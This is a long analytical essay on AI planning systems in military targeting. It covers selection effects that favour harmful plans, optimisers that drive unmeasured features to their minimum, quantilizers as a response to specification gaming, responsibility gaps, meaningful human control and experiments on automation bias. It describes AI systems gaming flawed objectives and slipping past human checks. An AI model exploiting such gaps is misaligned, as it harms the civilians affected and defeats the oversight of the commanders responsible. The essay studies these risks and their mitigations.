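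Fat-tailed distributions, such as power laws, produce enormous scores fairly often, so the winner is usually an extreme outlier. A head start of half a unit hardly matters next to a score of several hundred. A wider spread still helps, but only by a fixed factor. For a power law with tail index ν (a higher ν means thinner tails), the odds ratio settles at (1 + γ)<sup>ν</sup>, where γ is the extra spread of the unethical strategies. With ν = 7, the ratio is only 1.4 for an extra spread of 5%, but 17 for 50%.

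Beale and colleagues also ran simulations with 10,000 strategies, of which 10% were unethical. The chance that the top-scoring strategy was unethical came out as follows:

| Advantage of unethical strategies | Thin tails (normal) | Fatter tails (Student *t*, 12 degrees of freedom) | Fattest tails (Student *t*, 4 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average score 0.5 higher | 41% | 20% | 12% |
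| Spread 20% wider | 54% | 34% | 18% |
| Both | 87% | 50% | 21% |

Research on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, suggests that the effect of selecting for high scores depends on how the errors in those scores are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treated a score as an option's true value plus an error. They proved that when the error has fat enough tails, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no gain in true value, because the selected options are those with the largest errors. When the error has thin enough tails and is independent of the true value, the true value keeps rising with the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds only a weak problem with normal errors and a potentially severe one with power-law errors.

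Thin tails are therefore harmful in one set of results and helpful in the other, but both can be true because they concern different things. Kwa and colleagues study the tails of the error and ask how good the chosen plan is overall, while Beale and colleagues study the tails of the score and ask whether the chosen plan is unethical. A search might find a plan that is better on balance than any the staff would have drawn up, but that also causes a harm they would have refused to cause. Anyone who thinks that military gains can't make up for certain harms has more reason to worry about Beale and colleagues' result.

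The reassuring result also assumes that the error is independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues say does not seem to hold in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and constructs a case in which the error depends on the goal in such a way that the goal is lowest when the measure is highest.

### How well the model fits war

The model comes from finance, and its definition of "unethical" fits war badly because it depends on whether anyone will penalise an action. Banks have paid about $276 billion in penalties for various kinds of misconduct, but the families of people killed in an air strike can't fine an air force or take their business elsewhere. Under this definition, a strike that kills a hundred civilians counts as ethical if nobody will ever penalise it, while a careful and lawful strike that leads to an outcry could count as unethical.

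One possible repair is to let *C* stand for the harm itself, weighted as the commander would weight it if they knew about it. The algebra stays the same, because it only requires a loss that the score leaves out. But the share of harmful plans then becomes much harder to estimate, because there are no court records or fines to base an estimate on.

A more doubtful assumption is that harmful plans are otherwise as good as harmless ones. Many harmful plans are militarily useless, so a search for military effect would not favour them. The assumption is more plausible when a single act causes both the military success and the harm. For example, destroying the last bridge to an island town stops the enemy's supplies by stopping everyone's. Measures that spare civilians also often reduce the chance of success. A smaller bomb may fail to destroy the target, and a delay may let it escape. In such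 cases, a score that leaves out harm to civilians will rank the less careful plan higher.

The number of options also matters, but a simple count can exaggerate it by treating a thousand versions of one air strike, each a minute apart, as a thousand different plans. Beale and colleagues recognise that similar strategies tend to have similar returns, and sketch a way to estimate how many distinct options a large set contains. The effect should be small for a staff comparing three courses of action, but could be large for software that scores millions of combinations of targets, aircraft, weapons and times.

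Military scores also often have a maximum, such as the complete destruction of a depot. If harmless plans can reach that maximum too, harmful plans have no advantage there, and the choice depends on something else, such as speed or cost. The model does not cover this case because it assumes that unethical strategies can always score higher than ethical ones.

The principle gives good reason to expect harmful plans to be over-represented near the top of a ranking when the same act causes both the harm and the military effect. But there is no sound way to apply its percentages to war.

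### What happens to things nobody measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that keeps changing the world to better meet its objective, which includes only some of the features a person cares about. All these features compete for limited resources, so at some point one can increase only if another decreases.

They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose, for illustration, that the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the software measures and maximises only the first two. The total rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four values are 5. But the software keeps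 going, because it can still raise the first two by lowering the others. By the time variety and well-being have fallen to zero, the total is about 14, which is worse than at the start. Anyone watching only revenue and engagement would have seen steady improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. If a missing feature were any higher, the machine could improve its score by lowering it and using the freed resources to raise a measured feature, so it would not have settled. The lowest level may be tolerable, but their second theorem gives the conditions for a large loss. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing feature must be able to fall very low. Under those conditions,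 any incomplete objective eventually leaves the person worse off, however carefully they chose what to include.

These conditions are quite strong for a military plan, because a strike is not improved endlessly and many of the things planners leave out do not compete with what they measure. Ruining a town's library, for example, doesn't help an attack on a depot. But a town's electricity, roads and fuel often supply the enemy too, and in those cases the theorem's trade-off is real. The result also shows that better optimisation doesn't solve the problem, since a better planner may find a plan that exploits the water supply where a weak one would miss it.

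### Ways to reduce the risk

If selection favours plans with lucky errors, one response is to estimate the chosen plan's harm again. The second estimate has to be independent, so different people should make it, using different data. In the example with the limit of five, a plan that would cause ten deaths and has passed the first check has only a 4.8% chance of passing an independent second check.

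Staff can lose this benefit in two ways. One is to respond to each failure by sending the next plan that passed the first check. The chance that at least one of 100 ten-death plans passes both checks is about 20%, and with 1,000 plans it is about 90%. The other is to use a second estimate that repeats the errors of the first. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, a deadly plan that passed the first check will pass the second about 63% of the time. Adding reviewers does little to fix this. Arbuzov gives a formula for the number of independent judges a panel is equivalent to, *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ], where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their biases. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges. Their random errors average out, so the panel becomes more confident while keeping nearly all its shared bias.

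Planners can also adjust the estimates before they choose. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". It moves each estimate towards what past experience would suggest, and moves less reliable estimates further. For example, suppose that strikes of a certain kind have killed ten people on average, with a standard deviation of three, and that the errors in new estimates have the same standard deviation. The correction then moves a new estimate halfway to the average, so an estimate of four deaths becomes seven and the plan exceeds the limit of five. This works only if someone has counted the deaths from earlier strikes accurately.

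A cruder method is to add a safety margin for uncertainty. If planners add one standard deviation to each estimate, a plan passes only if its original estimate is two deaths or fewer. Among a hundred plans that would each kill ten people, the chance that at least one passes falls from 99% to 32%, but with a thousand such plans it rises back to 98%. The margin therefore has to grow with the size of the search. It also rejects more acceptable plans, since one that would really kill two people now passes only half the time instead of 84% of the time. Neither method helps with harms that the formula leaves out, such as harm to hospital patients, because the formula's measure of uncertainty leaves them out too.

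People are better placed to notice such a harm, but checking every strategy by hand would take too long. Beale and colleagues therefore propose examining only those with the highest scores. In their simulation with thin tails and both advantages, 10% of all strategies were unethical, compared with 39% of the top 200. An inspector who read those 200 would find nearly 80 unethical strategies and could use them to work out what the score was missing. Beale and colleagues also suggest changing the search so that it rejects unethical outcomes as it goes.

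This seems like a good use of a planner's time before a war, when there may be weeks to study 200 plans and correct the software, but it is less useful during a campaign. It also assumes that careful inspectors can tell a harmful plan from a harmless one. For the island town, they would have to find out where the hospital gets its fuel.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave every feature that its objective doesn't mention unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. To do this, it would need to track a large set of things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to update the objective regularly as they see what is changing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work if the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world too fast for people to react. Wiener was also concerned about speed. An air campaign that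 hits a thousand targets in a day is far from meeting the condition that people have time to react.

### Choosing at random among good plans

Another approach is to search less hard. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the "quantilizer". As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top 10% or 1%, instead of taking the very best.

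A quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction *q* makes any particular action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This guarantees that the expected hidden harm rises by at most the same factor, which is 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%, even if nobody knows what the hidden harm is. If plans drawn up by officers cause an average of 0.2 deaths that the estimates miss, a quantilizer choosing from the top 10% of those plans would cause at most 2 on average. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may always choose the one plan whose hidden harm is enormous.

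The drawback of a quantilizer is that it rarely does anything brilliant. If it chose from the top 1% of human moves, it would have played AlphaGo's move 37, which a human would play about once in 10,000 times, at most 1% of the time.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. *When to use quantilization*, an essay by the researcher Ryan Carey, explains that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but their own behaviour should show how to avoid them. If officers have never cut off a whole town, such plans will be rare in the base distribution and will stay fairly rare after the selection. If earlier campaigns did it routinely, such plans will be common in the base distribution, and the quantilizer could make them up to ten times as common. The guarantee limits only the average harm from a single choice, so a small amount of expected harm from each strike could add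 up to a great deal over a thousand strikes. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The theory also assumes a limit to how much *better* an action can be than its score suggests. Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unlimited, only imitation of people carries a guarantee. Carey also tested the method in three simple simulations (a car in a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball table), each with a faulty score. Quantilizers did better than systems that maximised the score in all three. But they clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and with pinball, the only simulation where the theory offered a guarantee.

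These results are modest, and a commander may find it hard to explain why a random draw decided which plan went ahead. The bound still helps people think about how far a machine's plans should depart from what experienced people would do.

### How often this happens in real targeting

Mathematics alone can't establish how common such plans are, because each calculation needs measured inputs, including the size of the errors, how far they are shared, how many separate options the software searches, and what fraction of those options would cause serious harm. There are no public figures for these in real targeting.

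Vilkkumaa and Liesiö could separate the effect of selection from ordinary optimism only because they had the estimated cost of every option, including the rejected ones, and the final cost of those that went ahead. They note that few firms keep such careful records, and that these are likely to be confidential. To do the same, an armed force would have to keep the casualty estimate for every plan its software considered and investigate the deaths from every strike it carried out. Establishing how many people a strike killed is much harder than finding the final cost of a road, which appears in the accounts. If a strike causes a death from dirty water two months later, there may be no record linking the two.

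## Whether a commander who approves a machine's plan controls it

Nobody knows how often planning software proposes harmful strikes, so much depends on the person who approves each one. If that person controls the plan, they may be able to stop a harmful one, and it is fair to hold them accountable if they don't. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether approval gives this control, and some think the freedom to refuse matters more.

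An invented case makes their answers easier to compare. An enemy is moving sixty tanks to the front by rail. The commander's staff propose bombing a rail yard, which would delay the tanks by a day and kill or injure an estimated four civilians. The planning system recommends destroying an unstaffed drainage pump beside a deep railway cutting, an option nobody on the staff had considered. Heavy rain is due that night, and the system forecasts that the cutting will flood and delay the tanks by four days. The database lists the pump as railway equipment, so it counts as a military target. It is not on the no-strike list, nobody lives near it, and the casualty estimate is zero. The commander has the authority to approve the strike, and the aircraft overhead must turn back for fuel in ten minutes.

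The same pump keeps sewage out of the wells in a village downstream. If it stops, about twenty villagers will die of disease over the next two months. A local drainage engineer could have predicted this, but the wells are not in the database.

### The case for trusting a plan nobody understands

Simpson's argument starts from the "unpredictable brilliance" he expects of planning systems. A plan is unpredictably brilliant if it proves decisive but experts would probably have rejected it, even on a machine's recommendation. A commander who accepts only plans that look sensible gives up these brilliant ones, but can defend every decision by the usual standards.

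A surprising plan goes against the accepted principles of military planning, so the commander cannot use those principles to tell whether it is a good one. Simpson concludes that the commander can judge the plan only by how reliable the system's recommendations are in general.

Testing and procurement staff, not the commander, established that reliability, and someone senior then authorised the system for operations. Simpson thinks a commander who uses the system as directed is not to blame if the plan turns out badly. Responsibility rests mainly with the people and institutions that authorised the system and regulate its use. The same reasoning applies to unsurprising plans, because the authorisation covers them too. Commanders would also lose their claim to praise, and Simpson expects a "post-heroic era" in which armies no longer celebrate great generals.

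To show that a human in the loop can lack responsibility, Simpson imagines a future version of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. It has to hit 1,000 targets in five seconds, and it fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator formally approves every shot but has no time to make an informed decision about any. Holding the operator liable for a mistake would be exploitative, because it would let the armed force avoid its own responsibility. Simpson argues that a plan too strange to assess has the same effect as one that arrives too fast to assess.

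Simpson holds that some person or institution is always responsible for a death, but being responsible is different from being blameworthy. The test for blame is "wide proportionality", which weighs harm to innocent people against the good that an act is expected to do. If the system's expected benefits justified its risks when officials authorised it, nobody may be to blame for a later death, even if the person was wrongly killed.

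Simpson then considers an objection from medicine, where a patient may turn down a reliable machine's advice because nobody can explain it, and accept a worse chance of recovery. Simpson replies that the patient is taking that risk personally, while commanders are deciding the risk to their soldiers. Soldiers accepted a high level of personal risk when they joined, and in return their commanders must expose them only to the risk necessary for the campaign. Commanders are therefore not free to give up better results for the sake of an explanation. If the system's plan would serve the campaign better, with less risk to soldiers and civilians, and the armed force knows this, commanders have "a duty to comply".

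### The missing step about civilians

Simpson writes mostly about the risks that following a strange plan will make the mission fail or get the commander's own troops killed. He argues that a plan outside the usual range almost always makes some soldiers safer and puts others in more danger, perhaps without their knowledge.

Simpson does set a condition for civilians, but he states it for autonomous weapons. Such weapons must pose less risk to non-combatants than the same armed force would pose without them, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. An armed force may not protect its own soldiers by exposing civilians to more danger. Simpson then applies his account of responsibility and blame to planning systems. The condition should apply to those systems too, since it makes no difference to the villagers whether a machine chose the pump or only suggested it.

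Strange plans are a concern for civilians because they can shift risk from some civilians to others, just as they do among soldiers. Officers tend to attack familiar targets, such as rail yards, and the people who wrote the checks on the machine's plans had those targets in mind. An attack on a drainage pump endangers people whom nobody was thinking about. The plan may still rank first, because the attack that fouls the wells also floods the railway.

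Civilians also have less protection against a bad plan than soldiers do. Simpson points out that troops can often see that an order breaks with normal tactics and is dangerous. A tank crew sent into a town without infantry can object before it leaves, but civilians don't know that the plan exists. They also haven't consented to any risk, so the reply to the medical objection doesn't cover them.

The track record is likely to be one-sided too. An armed force soon learns whether the tanks arrived late and how many of its own soldiers died, but it may never learn why people in a village fell ill. A system could therefore build an excellent record without anyone knowing much about its effect on civilians.

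An overall record can mislead even as a guide to military success. Suppose a system has made 1,000 recommendations and 90% of them worked. Of the 950 ordinary plans, 92% worked, but of the 50 surprising ones, only 52% did. The commander looking at the pump needs the figure for surprising plans, so Simpson goes a little too far in saying that general reliability is all there is to go on. But 50 plans is a small sample. Even if investigators found that none of the 50 had caused serious civilian harm, the true rate of such harm among surprising plans could still be nearly 6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

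This weakens the duty to comply. The armed force knows only that the *estimate* is lower for the strange plan, with zero expected casualties for the pump and four for the rail yard. That difference may seem to oblige the commander to approve the plan, but the duty applies only if the force knows that the system reduces risk to civilians. Simpson adds in a note that even afterwards nobody can compare a plan with the one they rejected, because the rejected plan never happened. An armed force could show that a system reduces the risk only by counting deaths carefully over many operations, with and without it.

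His account of blame fits the pump case better. The commander used the system as directed and had no sign of wells nearby. The officials who authorised the system had months to ask what its estimates left out. If they tested only whether its plans worked, they are responsible for the deaths and probably blameworthy as well.

### Responsibility gaps

Others have argued that in some cases nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions pass control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

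Machines that learn upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a Mars rover learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer correctly implemented a suitable algorithm. The rover chose its route using what it had learned on Mars. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold either person responsible, and this is the responsibility gap.

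Matthias argues that a person can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do, or one that handles too many variables too quickly. One example is the controller for 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. Another is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no specialist. Requiring a specialist to confirm each diagnosis would be pointless, because a clinic with a specialist would not need the software. Similarly, an armed force buys a planning system because its staff cannot search through so many options, so they cannot check its search by repeating it.

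Matthias also rejects the kind of evidence Simpson relies on. The fact that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not settle who is responsible when a particular lift goes wrong. A natural reply is that whoever accepted a 3% failure rate is responsible for the failures, which seems right when they knew what a failure would look like. The reply is less convincing for the pump, because officials who accepted that one plan in ten might fail to delay the enemy did not thereby accept poisoned wells.

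Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. The candidates include the designers and the officer who ordered its use. In a passage quoted by Danaher (2017) in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Sparrow argues that the more autonomous such weapons become, the less fair it is to hold designers or commanders responsible for what the weapons do, and that nobody can punish a machine. Insisting that the officer take the blame would sometimes mean blaming officers for "actions over which they had no control". According to Schieman, Sparrow concludes that no autonomous weapon could meet the requirements of just conduct in war, insofar as those requirements demand that someone answer for unjustified killing.

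Simpson rejects that conclusion because he accepts some wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame, provided that some person or body was responsible for the system and had good reason to authorise it. Sparrow considers a death for which nobody can properly be held responsible a reason not to use the weapon.

Sparrow's argument does not apply directly to the pump, because the commander could have said no. But the commander did not meet Matthias's other condition, knowledge of the relevant facts. The gap is also probably narrower than in the rover case, because someone decided which databases to connect and which harms to count, and investigators could find out who. They might discover that dozens of people each made a small and fairly reasonable decision, in which case many people would share responsibility, each deserving little blame.

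### Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Critics of autonomous weapons often say that people must keep "meaningful human control", a disputed standard under which humans must have enough understanding, time and power to answer for an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to say exactly what this standard requires in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They think being in the loop is not enough, since a person may be able to press a button but have too little information, or too few options, to influence what matters.

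Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who studied when people are responsible for everyday actions. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help, know they should go out, and still be unable to do it. Their behaviour does not respond to reasons they accept, so they lack the control that responsibility requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to people and machines together, as one decision-making mechanism. They set two conditions, both necessary.

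The first is *tracking*. The whole arrangement must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them and the attack would have to change. Getting the right answer is not enough. In one of their examples, an image classifier tells wolves from huskies without error, but only because most of the wolf photographs have snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

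The second is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of the harm. A driver too drunk to avoid a crash is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail without bad intentions. The programmers know the system's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

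The pump plan fails the tracking condition. The system would have recommended the same plan whether or not anyone drank from the wells, and nothing would have prompted the commander to correct it in ten minutes. An armed force could test for this long before a war by adding a village to a simulated map, leaving everything else unchanged and seeing whether the plan changes. The plan probably fails the tracing condition too, because the commander, who expected to answer for the strike, did not know that the system had no drainage data, and the engineers who knew this did not expect to answer for the strike.

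The theory doesn't settle whose reasons count, or which of their reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this depends on moral views that people can dispute. If the only relevant reason was to delay the tanks, the system tracked it very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that people can have full control over a system and use it badly. A commander who knew about the wells and bombed the pump anyway could meet both conditions.

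### Control before deployment

Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, thinks the tracking condition is too demanding. Suppose someone sets an office thermostat to 72°F and forgets that a visiting colleague will fall ill if the room is too cold. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, so it doesn't track the moral reason to raise the temperature. Wood argues that the person still controls the thermostat but has been careless. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air doesn't control where the bullet lands, but does control the rifle and is using it criminally.

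Wood concludes that people can control an autonomous weapon by setting limits beforehand, even if they don't watch it and can't call it back. In his main example, a weapon uses radar, sound and ground vibration to recognise tanks but can't distinguish them from bulldozers. The person deploying it can choose an area without building sites, send it at night when farm machinery is idle, require several sensors to agree, and program it to switch itself off after an hour. A tragic mistake is still possible, but the same is true when a soldier throws a grenade into a building, and the soldier still controls the grenade. For Wood, control depends on people setting the rules the weapon follows, which he calls the "policy loop", a term from Sean Welsh.

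Wood acknowledges that the argument assumes people are acting in good faith and understand the weapon well, and that it excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Wood also notes that it is not a general defence of autonomous weapons, since there may be other reasons not to use them.

Wood is much more worried about software that only gives advice. A weapon can be "will-extending" if a person decides what to attack and the machine carries out that decision. Decision-support systems are his prime example of "will-offloading" systems, because people tend to hand decisions to them. If officers defer to the recommendations, he argues, they are "not meaningfully controlling anything", even though a human makes every final choice. He allows that good design and training can prevent this. On this view, an autonomous weapon can be under firmer human control than a strike a person has approved.

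This is nearly the opposite of Simpson's conclusion that a commander does their duty by deferring to a system with a good record. Wood thinks such a commander has stopped acting as a moral agent. Wood's distinction seems mostly right in the pump case. The commander chose the goal of delaying the tanks, but the machine found the means, and the commander had not considered drainage until it appeared on the screen.

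The distinction is less sharp than Wood suggests. He says that people who deploy autonomous weapons must think through the whole attack in advance, but they could do so carelessly. A commander using a planning system could also set limits first, such as no attacks on equipment that moves or cleans water. That rule would have saved the village if someone had thought of it, but each such rule also removes some of the surprising plans that made the system worth having. Officers could reduce deference more easily by writing down their own plan, and the outcomes they would refuse to accept, before they look at the machine's. Wood notes that a recommendation seen first is likely to frame all later thinking.

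### Control and judgment

Some of this disagreement arises because people expect two different things from the officer who approves a strike: control, meaning that what happens depends on the officer's decisions, and judgment, meaning that the officer has understood and weighed what is at stake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a writer who prefers the word "control" partly because "judgment" is "more passive", although the Pentagon's rules refer to human judgment.

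Control and good judgment can exist separately. An officer who sets tight limits on a weapon but never thinks about the people living nearby has control but shows poor judgment. A junior analyst who realises what the pump does, but can't reach anyone with the power to stop the strike, shows good judgment but has no control. The commander already has complete control over whether the bomb falls, so a better abort button would not help. The commander needs better information for judging whether it should fall, such as a map of the drains.

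The commander also has no influence over which plans appear on the screen. *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay from Stanford's research institute FSI, links a person's "cognitive autonomy" both to control over how their choices are set up and to the ability to form their own goals. The commander chose the goal here, but someone else designed the yes-or-no screen. A commander who could ask for the best three plans that leave all water equipment alone would have more control and would probably judge better.

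The commander also has to judge separately whether a surprising plan will work and whether it is right. Simpson's argument is strong on the first question, because the commander can't check a flood forecast in ten minutes and may have to rely on the system's record. But whether it is acceptable to destroy a pump depends on what the pump does for people, and the commander doesn't need to be brilliant to understand that. He or she can call an engineer and ask what else the pump drains.

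The engineer may not answer in time, but the commander would still know that "zero" on the screen means no expected casualties near the explosion, and that nobody has checked for harm beyond that. This is a stronger reason to hesitate over an unfamiliar target than over a rail yard, because officers have seen what usually happens after a rail yard is bombed.

### The value of being able to refuse

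In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons would obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. They still object to the weapons, because those laws permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never require it, so a soldier can always decide not to shoot.

Their best-known example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell once saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell held his fire, partly because the man had come to seem like a fellow human being rather than a "Fascist".

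Others have used such stories to argue that war needs compassion, which machines lack. The usual reply, which Arkin relied on, is that soldiers also act out of anger and fear. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this reply by basing their argument on choice. They value a soldier's ability to refuse for any reason, even on a whim, because it means that nobody's death is settled in advance. They see this as part of the human dignity of both the soldier and the person targeted. They also make the more practical point that autonomous weapons could constantly attack every lawful target they find, whereas human armies have always left many alone.

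They allow two exceptions. If autonomous weapons reduced suffering dramatically, that could outweigh the objection. Part of the argument would also weaken if it were possible to build weapons that sometimes held back as people do, though they see few signs that any state plans to build them.

This argument applies to plans that are lawful but wrong. Suppose the commander does reach the engineer and learns about the wells with three minutes left. The legal adviser thinks the strike is probably still lawful, because delaying sixty tanks by four days is a large military advantage and deaths from disease weeks later may be too remote to count. None of the checks has changed, but the commander can still say no, even if nobody wrote a rule about wells beforehand. Refusal therefore differs from no-strike lists and casualty thresholds, which limit only harms that someone thought of in advance.

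Shany and Shereshevsky do not think their objection applies directly to decision-support systems, because the person keeps the formal power to refuse. They argue that officers who defer to a machine presumably do so because they think it is better at identifying lawful targets, and that these officers can still decide to spare a lawful target. Soldiers have always faced pressure from comrades and superiors, and the law still holds them responsible for their choices.

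The commander's power to refuse may be enough to protect dignity as Shany and Shereshevsky understand it, but it protects the village only if the commander uses it. The commander may be less likely to refuse than Orwell was, because Orwell could see a man struggling with his trousers and the commander sees a symbol for a pump. An officer may also take a screen full of passed checks to mean that the strike should go ahead, when it shows only that the rules allow it. Experiments can measure how often people follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias.

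A duty to comply would further narrow the commander's power to refuse. A commander who knows about the wells can still refuse, because Simpson includes risk to civilians among the things a commander must minimise. Simpson's view conflicts with Shany and Shereshevsky's when an officer can say only that something about the plan seems wrong. Simpson would expect that officer to follow a system with a better record, while Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve the officer's power to refuse without an explanation.

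An experienced officer's unease may reflect a real danger that nobody has put into words, but it may also be a dislike of anything new. Refusing a plan can also cause harm. When Orwell chose not to shoot, one man lived and the war was largely unaffected. But if the commander rejects the pump plan on a hunch, the tanks may reach the front on time and kill the commander's own soldiers. Or the staff may return to their first proposal, bombing the rail yard from the air, which is expected to cause four civilian casualties.

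## Experiments on people who receive machine advice about targets

A commander who is free to refuse a machine's plan may still trust it too much (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). Psychologists first found both in civilian life. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) wrote that people sometimes rely on human forecasters when an algorithm would do better, and that little was known about why. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite, that people preferred algorithms to human judgment. Only a few experiments have tested how people respond to machine advice about military targets, and their results seem to conflict.

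### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of future officers with civilians. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, completed a survey that took about 12 minutes. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university and had taken the same test in 2022.

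Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one was friendly or hostile, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then keep or change their answer. The survey described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but the advice was actually right or wrong at random.

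The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These rates are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

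Those rates understate how persuasive the advice was, because people whose first answer was already wrong agreed with the wrong advice and had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, cadets gave up about one in nine of their right answers when the advice was wrong, and the public about one in three.

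Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and they conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. These figures are weak evidence that cadets often reject good advice, because they count everyone who kept their answer after right advice, apparently including those who had already answered correctly and agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer. Rejecting good advice can still kill, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode their system's correct identification of an airliner in 1988.

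The difference in automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI protected the cadets. Yet within the combined sample, people with more AI knowledge and experience followed wrong advice about as often as everyone else. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice on a question with two possible answers, which is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

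The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample. The cadets took the test three years later, after much more exposure to AI tools, and had volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit. They had not yet served as officers, and no lives depended on their answers.

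Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the label was uninformative in this experiment because the "tested" advisers were right no more often than the others. This matters for how armed forces authorise these systems, because a commander who relies on such a label depends on what the testers measured.

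The public sample came from a larger study of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think the middle group knows enough to trust the technology but not enough to recognise its limits.

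This is plausible, but the figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. They show who was easiest to influence, not necessarily who made the most mistakes. The sample also included few real experts, with only 25 people answering both quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

### A robot's advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their participants played the operator of an armed drone, and the instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave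 its opinion, the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it had warned participants that it could be wrong.

In a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, people changed their identification of a target 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed with them. In an online experiment with 423 participants, they did so 67.3% of the time. In the laboratory, 72.1% of first answers were right, but only 53.8% of final answers were right after the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. People changed their decisions about firing at similar rates.

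Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. Online participants changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements even when the robot was replaced by a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. People were somewhat less willing to change their answer if they had first identified the target as civilian, which suggests they took the simulated killing seriously.

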